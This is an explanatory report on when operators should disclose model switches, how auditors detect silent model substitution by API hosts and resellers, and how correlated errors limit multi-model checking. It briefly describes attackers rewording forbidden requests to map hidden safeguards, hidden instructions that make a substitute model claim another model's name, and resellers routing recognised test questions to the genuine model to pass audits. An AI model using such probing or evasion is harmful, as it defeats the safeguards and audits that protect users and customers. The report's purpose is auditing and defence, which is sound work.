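*Price* is a related reason, though how much it matters depends on how people pay. Where Anthropic charges by usage, it bills a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it, so the customer does not pay the higher price for the weaker model's answer. But to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it also charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those flagged for biology. Without a notice, a customer whose request was blocked and then answered by a fallback model could find two charges for one question and no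 explanation. Subscribers pay the same amount whichever model answers, so a switch at a usage limit gives them a weaker product for the same money, which is fair enough if the plan described the limit beforehand.

For work like the insurer's, the best argument for telling users is that they need to know how carefully to read. A claims handler who has seen hundreds of good drafts from the large model will reasonably stop checking every clause number. If a weaker model writes the next draft under the same letterhead, the handler will trust it just as much, without evidence that its drafts are as good. The Codex subscriber wrote that the difference between the two models was "apparent", but that was an expert who used the tool all day, and few people could spot a change of model from one letter.

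But notices also add clutter. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes the "jumble" of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers that OpenAI's users faced in July. The Decoder observes that most users don't know that models with different abilities exist, so "GPT-5.6 Luna answered" would mean nothing to them. This is a fair objection to notices that give only a model's name. OpenAI's safety-check message is more informative because it warns that the faster model "may be less capable of handling complex requests". Frequent notices are harder to defend, because people soon stop reading them.

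Notices can also help people *probe safeguards*. An attacker can reword a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing to learn where the limit lies. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the hidden safeguards in Fable 5. It argued that visible safeguards have to withstand such attempts and take longer to build, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and catch fewer innocent people by mistake. Catching more innocent people is a real drawback of openness, and Anthropic accepted it when it called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

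Hiding a switch also protects the operator less than it seems to. The Codex subscriber discovered the switch within hours using only the tool's logs, and a determined attacker would look at least as hard. The operator can reasonably withhold the exact rule and threshold while disclosing that a switch happened and which model answered.

Disclosure is hardest to get right when the user is distressed. Someone who has just written about suicide might take a banner about a "safety model" as a sign that the product is watching them or passing them on to somebody else. This worry is plausible, though neither OpenAI's statement nor the press coverage includes evidence of how distressed users react to such notices. Not telling users is also risky, because people who confide in a product may feel deceived when they find out about the switch, and many of those who complained in September 2025 said they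 felt patronised. A small, neutral label on the answer, with an explanation one click away, seems the best compromise. The notice should not mention the user's state of mind, which the classifier may have misjudged.

### When is a switch material?

An operator can't announce every change behind the screen, so it needs a way to decide which ones to announce. A switch is material if people who rely on the answer would have good reason to act differently if they knew about it. They might check the answer more closely, wait for the usual model, object to the price or decide not to send the data. Three questions cover most cases:

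1. Did the user choose this model, or did the operator promise it or charge extra for it?
2. Will the request go to a company or country that the user or the contract has not accepted?
3. On requests of this kind, does the substitute make more serious mistakes, refuse more often, take much longer or read less of the material?

The switch is material if the answer to any of these questions is "yes". An operator that hasn't tested the substitute on such requests should answer "yes" to the third question, because an untested model's output needs careful reading. The reason for the switch doesn't affect whether it is material, but it helps the operator decide whether to show a label, offer a choice or return an error.

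The September 2025 safety switch was material for anyone who had selected GPT-4o, even if the stricter model gave better answers. The Codex switch was material on the first question and probably the third. If GitHub only moved traffic to another host of the same model in July, the first question gives "no", but the other two remain open, since hosts of the same model can differ in where they process data and in how much text they accept. (A new version under an old name can be material too, but the operator can test that before it goes live.)

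The insurer's router passes the test because the service normally chooses between the small and the large model, no handler chose either one, and the insurer has tested both on the letters they usually get. A general description in the handlers' guide is enough, with the model's name available to anyone who wants it.

For the 200 fallback letters, the answer to the first question is "no", because the handlers did not choose the large model. The answer to the second depends on the fallback's host, which is another company. The insurer's privacy staff should decide in advance whether that host may receive claim files and in which countries. Without their approval, the service should show the handler an error and keep the letter in a queue.

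Suppose they have approved it, and the insurer then tests both models on the same 200 past claims that ended in part payment. The large model cites the wrong policy clause in 4 letters and the fallback in 14. If a normal month resembles the test, the fallback adds about ten such letters. The checking model will catch some of them, as it did with the flooded kitchen, but the insurer can't assume it will catch them all. A wrong clause could lead a policyholder to give up a valid claim or dispute a correct decision, so the answer to the third question is "yes".

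The handler should therefore see a notice above the draft: "A substitute model wrote this draft because the usual one was unavailable. The substitute cites the wrong clause more often, so please check the clause before sending." A button next to the notice should hold the letter until the large model is working again. Most claims letters can wait an hour, and a handler who knows the policy well can decide which ones. The whole department has about ten such letters per working day, so the notice should stay rare enough for people to read it. If the insurer ever sends letters without a handler, nobody will see the notice, so the service should hold the hard letters automatically.

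The policyholder doesn't need this notice. The letter states the insurer's decision, the insurer is responsible for getting the clause right, and knowing that one model replaced another would not help the policyholder check the clause. But if the insurer had promised to process claims only in certain countries and the fallback model ran elsewhere, the insurer would owe the policyholder an explanation, however good the letter was.

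## Can outsiders check which model gave an answer?

The switches in ChatGPT, Codex and Claude became known because the company announced them or users noticed. *Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one named and billed, without saying so. A host usually does this for money, charging for a large model while running a small one that costs less. The insurer's provenance record wouldn't reveal this, because the insurer copied its large model's name from the host.

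Outsiders can't find out by asking the model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, even on DeepSeek's own service. A dishonest host can also add a hidden instruction that makes a substitute model give the advertised model's name, which worked on every substitute Tian tested. The host also controls any model name that its software returns, just as Cursor chose the identifier that revealed the model underlying Composer 2. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the text of the answers.

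### Why an audit needs many answers

Models generate words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in many ways, and two models often give similar answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses this randomness as a test by asking for random digits or coin flips, because models produce some results more often than others. In Tian's experiments, Google's Gemma gave 3 as its "random" digit in 94% of fresh conversations. If a service claims to run Gemma, a single 3 is consistent with that claim, but other models sometimes give 3 too. Fifty answers with hardly any 3s would be very hard to explain if the service were running Gemma. The evidence builds up across independent requests, so one long answer can't replace many separate ones.

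A host trying to avoid detection would swap only some of the answers. If the host of the insurer's large model replaced 10% of them, 180 of the 1,800 letters a month would come from the substitute. An auditor who examined one letter would have a 90% chance of picking a genuine one and clearing the host, even with a perfect test. A sample of 200 letters would include about 20 from the substitute.

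Differences between honest hosts also make checking harder, because they don't all run a model in the same way. Many store its numbers at lower precision to save memory. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of hosts that offered the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in precision and software. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a host that left out the space at the start of each answer, which caused an earlier test to flag it every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged the host about a fifth of the time.

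### What the shadow API study found

Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) identified 17 of them by searching the code that researchers publish with their papers. The services appeared in 187 academic papers. The team then audited three popular resellers in depth, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (each endpoint is one model at one reseller).

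The main test was LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The team also tested the models on medical exam questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, so the first result does not appear to explain the second. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its thinking budget to save money. If so, customers received the model they paid for, but its answers were much worse than normal.

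| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 11 of 24 endpoints matched another model's fingerprint | Substitution, though a match is not proof |
| 3 more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did | Different behaviour |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to about 37% on medical questions | Different behaviour, since the fingerprint matched |
| In most comparisons, a statistical test could tell the reseller's answers from the official ones | Different behaviour |
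| In about a third of comparisons, response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's | Different behaviour, perhaps from retries or switching |

Even the 11 failures are a mixed group. One reseller's GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did much worse than the official version on a hard mathematics contest, so the fingerprint and the test score both point to a substitution. But four others matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so saving money is an unlikely motive. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up on standard tests. But such a small model is unlikely to come that close to GPT-5, so probably either the fingerprint was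 wrong or the resellers sent the mathematics questions to the real model.

The tool's error rate is also in dispute. On six endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest samples and missed 5% of the substitutes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. That paper promotes a rival test, but the gap is large enough that 45.83% should count as a rough figure for three resellers. It is little evidence about a host with a public agreement to sell the developer's models.

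Other audits confirm that the problem extends beyond those three. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and report silent model substitutions and bills that differed from the announced prices. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. They also tested seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed on five platforms and the higher-priced version on one. They note that a failure shows a mismatch with the official service but not its cause.

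### How API-TAIL works

The newest of these tests, from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), is designed to catch a host that swaps only a few answers, without accusing honest hosts over unusual settings. The auditor needs a working copy of the claimed model and sends the host ordinary requests, typically 200, keeping one answer to each.

The first step is to score how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The auditor feeds the question and the answer into the copy, which gives a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The less probable the word that actually came next, the greater the surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. From this the auditor subtracts the surprise that the model's own choice would bring on average at that point. Adding up these differences over the whole answer gives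 S, the excess surprise. Some texts are naturally harder to predict than others, so the auditor also adds up the variance expected at each word, which gives V. The score is

z = S / √V

or, in words, the excess surprise divided by the amount it normally varies. Suppose the claimed model would expect a total surprise of 120 in one of the insurer's letters, with a normal variation of 15, and the letter contains 168. Then S is 48 and z is 3.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one genuine answer in 700 scores above 3.

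In practice, honest hosts produce more high scores than that because their settings differ from the auditor's. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Hosts also add their own default instructions or penalties for repetition, usually without documenting them. These choices shift the scores of the whole batch, whereas substitution affects only the swapped answers. In the second step, the auditor therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. A single temperature can correct for a shift shared by all 200 answers, but not for 20 swapped ones. When Mei and colleagues left this step out, the test detected nothing in three of their four set-ups.

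The third step is to count the answers that still score above 3 and compare the count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and simulates audits of each. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that 95% of the simulated audits stay within, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. For 200 requests, the limits were between 5 and 8. If about 20 of the answers are swapped, roughly a third of those must therefore score above 3 for the audit to detect the substitute.

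Mei and colleagues checked for false alarms on 26 ordinary honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. The endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate failed 6.9% of its audits. To measure detection, the team mixed real answers from cheaper models into genuine ones at known rates. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and 0.33, 0.42 and zero in the other three.

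All three weak results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. Doubling the number of requests raised the first two to 0.62 and 0.71. The third stayed at zero, and even at 25% substitution the test detected it only 7% of the time. This gap matters because the previous version of a model is a likely substitute. A host may still have it running, and customers would hardly notice the difference.

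The test did much better than two earlier ones. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a set of answers from the host with a set from the genuine model and tests whether both could come from the same source. Zhu and colleagues rank each of the host's answers among 100 that they generate themselves. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from first to last. When Mei and colleagues required both tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither could detect 10% substitution in short answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since both tests assume that the auditor knows the settings. With known settings, the ranking test reliably detected hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety training, and it detected whole-model replacements better than competing tests did. But neither it nor Model Equality Testing could reliably detect a drop to 8-bit precision.

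An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. If the insurer's large model is open, the insurer could run the test on letters it has already received, and the host would have no way to recognise the audit. But a failed audit should only start an inquiry, because it may be a false alarm. A host with a false alarm rate of 6.9% that faced an independent audit every month would have a better than even chance of failing at least one in a year. One host that adds its own instructions, and says so in its documentation, failed 79% of the audits on short answers and 99% on long ones.

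### Checking a closed model

API-TAIL needs the model's weights, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. An auditor can still compare a reseller with the developer's own service, but these tests are weaker.

Fang and colleagues check whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises by asking for obscure numbers at the edge of what that model knows. A model often repeats the same wrong number, while other models tend to give different wrong numbers. The auditor collects questions that the official service answers consistently, measures how often its answers still vary, and checks whether the reseller's answers differ from the official ones more often than that. The test caught all 155 complete substitutions that would have made commercial sense and flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost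 about 67 cents. Partial substitution was harder to catch. The test detected it 95% of the time only when the reseller swapped at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the substitute.

Long conversations make it harder to check which model is answering. Tian describes a reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four exchanges and a cheaper one afterwards. Each request resends the whole conversation, so most of the cost comes late, and switching models this way saves more than half the bill in an eight-exchange conversation. The substitute also picks up the style of the earlier answers. A classifier recognised DeepSeek in 97% of conversations where DeepSeek gave every answer, but in only 72% of those where it took over from Claude Sonnet. Random-number tests calibrated on fresh conversations also wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine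 Gemma in all of them.

Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official service several times and ranking the reseller's reply among the results. With four official replies, a genuine reply from the reseller would still rank last one time in five by chance, so the test combines several exchanges. With four exchanges, it caught 81% of the substitutions, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%.

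A reseller that can spot a test can send it to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds, though it recognised none of the obscure-fact questions until it had seen an example. More fundamentally, all these comparisons use the developer's service as the reference, so if the insurer buys a closed model directly from its developer, it has no other official copy to compare it with.

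### What secure hardware adds, and what it costs

Secure hardware offers more direct evidence than statistical tests, which infer the model from its answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it is working on, so the host can run a program without being able to read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software when the program starts and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature before sending anything.

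If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights, the customer can compare it with one the developer has published, even when the weights are secret. Attestation can thus prevent a host from showing one file and running another, which model signing cannot. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider it the most robust defence against substitution. They point out that somebody has to publish the expected fingerprints, and that the software around the model needs to be open for outsiders to check it. The encrypted connection must also end inside the protected machine, or a gateway in front of it could send one request in ten elsewhere. If the resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash did run the right model with less thinking, attestation might not have caught them, because a reseller, like a customer, can set the amount of thinking for each request.

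The loss of speed from running models on secure hardware has become fairly small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% for a well-configured system, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection works. Cryptographic alternatives such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, are still too slow for live use, according to *OTRO* (2026), which also reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on secure hardware.

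The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also notes that designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. That weakness matters here because the host is the party being checked, and it may have the machine in its own building. Tampering with a chip is still much harder than changing a line in a routing table, so attestation would stop most hosts that only want to save money.

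### What to ask of a host

A contract can't detect a substitution, but it can settle what counts as one and oblige the host to explain a failed test. The insurer could ask for five things:

1. The host names the exact version and numerical precision of the model, and returns an error when it can't serve that model. The insurer has its own fallback and doesn't need a hidden one.
2. The host declares the settings that affect answers, including the default temperature, repetition penalties, added instructions, thinking budget and length limits, and gives notice before it changes them.
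3. The host says whether it runs the model itself or passes requests to another company, and names that company.
4. The insurer may test the service without warning. Both sides agree beforehand on the test, the number of requests and the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the host must produce its routing records after two failures in a row.
5. The host supplies attestation if its hardware allows it. For an open model, it could otherwise return the probabilities behind each answer, which Cai and colleagues found to be a stronger signal than text alone.

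The declared settings are worth asking for even if the host refuses everything else. An auditor who knows them can include them among the combinations that count as honest. The test then doesn't have to allow for every possible setting, so it can catch smaller swaps. The contract should specify numerical precision because the tests are poor at detecting changes in it. Without that clause, a host that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can also argue that it is still serving the same model.

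Small customers can rarely negotiate with a large host, but they can choose one that publishes this information. They can also avoid suppliers whose promises they could not enforce. Of the 17 services in the shadow API study, 15 belonged to individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

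## When several models agree, how much more likely is the answer to be right?

Even when a host serves the model it promised, the answer can be wrong, so many operators have a second model check the first. In the letter about the flooded kitchen, the second model corrected the clause. Usually the second model agrees and the draft goes through. That agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer the more often the two models make the same mistake, and they do so far more often than they would by chance.

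### How councils and critics work

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model, which Thomson Reuters calls the chair, combines their answers into one. The user also sees where the three models agreed and where they differed. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) explains that a single model may miss context or fill gaps with confident guesses, so users have reason to act sooner when the models agree and to verify the answer when they don't. CIOL's summary is that "users can move faster" when the models converge.

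Microsoft also uses the name Model Council, for the mode of Researcher that runs GPT and Claude in parallel. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a separate, unnamed judge model summarizes the two reports. The summary can point out differences in the size or interpretation of a figure, and findings that appear in only one report. Microsoft says users can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence".

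In Researcher's Critique mode, one model drafts a report and another checks whether its sources are reputable, whether it fully answers the question and whether every key claim has a citation. The user gets only the improved report, and the announcement mentions no way to see the original draft or a list of changes. So if the two models disagree about a figure, the user sees only the final version and, unlike a Council user, can't tell that there was a disagreement.

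### The arithmetic of agreement

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of questions. If each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, their answers match in a third of these cases, or on 0.33% of all questions. Both models are right on 90% × 90% = 81% of questions, so they agree on 81.33% in total. About 0.4% of the agreed answers (0.33 ÷ 81.33) are therefore wrong.

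Now suppose both models tend to fail on the same questions. Both fail on 6% of questions, and when they do, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. They agree on a wrong answer for 6% × 87% = 5.22% of questions. Each model also fails alone on another 4%, so both are right on the remaining 86%. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is 5.22 ÷ (86 + 5.22), or about 5.7%.

Agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to about 94%. A user who assumed that the models' errors were independent would expect more than 99%.

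The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Other tests have found less overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports about 60% for pairs of models on one leaderboard.

The 6% is an assumption, but a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to judge it. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together), then

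both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%, so 6% implies a correlation of about 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The example is therefore on the pessimistic side, but a milder one gives a similar picture:

| Both models wrong | Same wrong option when both fail | Agreed answers that are wrong |
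|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 33% | 0.4% |
| 4.5% (correlation of 0.39) | 60% | 3.1% |
| 6% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 87% | 5.7% |
| 10% (identical models) | 100% | 10% |

Disagreement carries more information than agreement does. In the example with 5.7%, the models disagree on 8.78% of questions, and on those each model is right only 46% of the time, compared with 90% overall. A user who sees a disagreement should therefore have much less confidence in either answer. But comparing the two models' answers reveals fewer than half of the first model's errors. The first model gets 10 of every 100 questions wrong, and on about five of those the second model gives the same wrong answer.

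### How often do models fail together?

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree just by being right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On the one with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

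Kohli asked what a unanimous verdict is worth. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. To express the overlap between the models, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

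With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel's votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

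Kohli's accuracy figures would probably be higher for current models on clearer questions, since the panel included older models such as GPT-4o and humans also disagreed about many of the items. But newer models still make many of the same errors as each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on grading work such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They expected such different designs to make different errors, but when Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The more expensive models from the same three vendors made those errors too.

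Some products also sample several answers from one model and treat repetition as a sign of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this practice using 265,000 samples collected by 53 people in a graduate course. All the samples came from three GPT-4.1 models, which are old by the standards of late 2026 and do not reason at length before answering. On graduate-level science questions, when the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate, so greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Newer models may do better, which makes 48% a poor estimate for a current product.

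Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected from each model's usual wrong choices. The numbers are very small and Ding calls the comparison exploratory, but the result is consistent with Kim's much larger study.

Some of this overlap comes from the tests. In Colombia, all 15 models missed the same five questions. One referred to a document the models were not given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. On the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Such questions may exaggerate how often models share a misconception. But the cause of the overlap matters less to the insurer, because claim files also have missing pages and policies have ambiguous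 clauses. If the handler's notes omit the plumber's report, the drafting model and the checking model will both work without it, and their agreement will not reveal that anything is missing.

### Why a vote can lose to the best model

Manrique and colleagues also let the 15 models vote. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. They attribute the vote's lower accuracy to the shared errors. Those are certainly part of the explanation, but so is giving every model an equal vote, including two that scored below 60%. A vote among only the four strongest might have done better.

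Kohli's panel performed similarly. It scored 0.2 percentage points higher than its best member on one set of questions, a difference small enough to be noise, and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than its best member on two others. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers in the counting.

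In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every model in a set gets wrong. A router, a vote or a cascade returns an answer that one of the models gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. That is a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so no way of choosing among the 67 models' answers could score above 94.8% on that set. With so few problems, the true co-failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

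The co-failure rate has to be measured directly, because pairwise correlations don't determine it. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. Model A fails on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C fails on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If it fails on 2 and 3 instead, all three never fail on the same question. In both cases every pair of models shares exactly one failure, so the pairwise correlations are identical, but the co-failure rate is 25% in the first case and zero in the second. On the mathematics problems, even a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3%, less than half of what Chen observed.

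The insurer can work out its own limit from its test of 200 part-payment claims, in which the large model cited the wrong clause 4 times and the fallback 14 times. Suppose the fallback also got three of the large model's four failed claims wrong. The co-failure rate is then 1.5%, and even a perfect method of choosing between the two drafts would correct only one letter in 200, which would hardly justify paying for a second draft of every letter.

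The limit does not apply to a model that writes a new answer. Critique's reviewer, or the chair of Perplexity's council, can produce a correct answer when every draft was wrong. It can also make a correct draft wrong, so the operator needs to count how often each happens.

### Does a checker from another developer help?

Operators often choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on whether simple claims were true from its internal activity as well as from its text. In one version of the internal test, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). In another version, that share was slightly higher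 for pairs from different families.

This follows from the formula. With two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that is wrong only 5% of the time reduces that share to 2.9%. An operator choosing between a more accurate checker and a less closely related one should probably take the more accurate one, and should test both on its own work if it can. Gorbett and colleagues note that their models judged fixed claims, and that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another wrote.

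The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to how similarly two models answer. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer, because strong models resembled other strong models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

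Sharing a developer does matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge and compared its marks with the true scores. Judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also underrated stronger models. An insurer that measures its letter service with a grader from the same company as the drafting model may therefore get scores that are too high.

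### When models read each other's answers

The models in a council usually answer separately. Some products let them discuss the question first, which makes agreement more common but not necessarily more informative.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, in which eight current models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. All eight reviews together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Nine models then acted as adjudicators. They unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from the AI reviews,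 and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. Conferences make bad decisions too, so these figures measure agreement with people, not the quality of the papers. They do show that the adjudicators' unanimity depended heavily on which reviews they read.

In an Anthropic experiment with a clearer right answer, described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), four agents had to make a joint decision. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option, and only some of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were an exception, at about 85%. The same could happen in a letter service if one model reads the policy, another reads the claim history and both see the handler's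 provisional decision. The insurer would do better to give one capable model the whole file, or at least to record each model's answer before it sees the others'.

### Where combining models helps

One reason to combine models despite these results is that an operator may not know which model is best for its task. In the Colombian test, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, lost to the other four, and scored about 10 percentage points more than the average model. Kohli similarly points out that an earlier study favouring panels compared them with the average judge rather than the best one. A panel thus reduces the risk of relying on a poor model. But an operator that tests its models on a few hundred graded cases can find the best one and may not need a panel.

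Variety can help too. Chen found that a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from one model, provided the models were about equally good. On one hard set of questions, the best model scored 85%, while at least one of 15 models was right 97% of the time. But it is difficult to know which model to believe. Chen tried four routers on an easier set, and none reliably beat the best single model. One of them, a language model that read a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

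There is some evidence that review by a second model helps. In Microsoft's test on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. It also beat Researcher using a single model by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers and a GPT model writes Critique's drafts, so the comparison with a Claude system may be affected by the bias that Kim and colleagues describe. The grader followed a written rubric for each task, which should limit this. Microsoft's announcement doesn't compare Critique with a second pass by the same model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using another developer's model.

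Checking for agreement can also save money. Ding found that a product could use 60% fewer samples, without making more errors, by stopping once a consensus appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch found that sending only doubtful cases to an expensive judge cut costs, though it added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of using several models is seeing where they disagree. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine models agreed and, by subtraction, on about 63% of the rest, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the second group. Disagreement can also narrow the review. If one model cites clause 4.2 and another cites clause 4.7, the handler can check those two clauses instead of rereading the whole policy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a lawyer who saw all the answers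 would nearly always have had the correct one among them, but would still have needed to recognise it.

### What a product may claim

An operator can truthfully tell users that two models gave the same answer, but it shouldn't call the answer "verified" or "independently confirmed" for that reason alone, because users will take this to mean that mistakes are very rare. Perplexity's advice to move faster when models agree is reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but applying it to a claims decision requires a measured error rate, and none of the evidence above was gathered on insurance letters.

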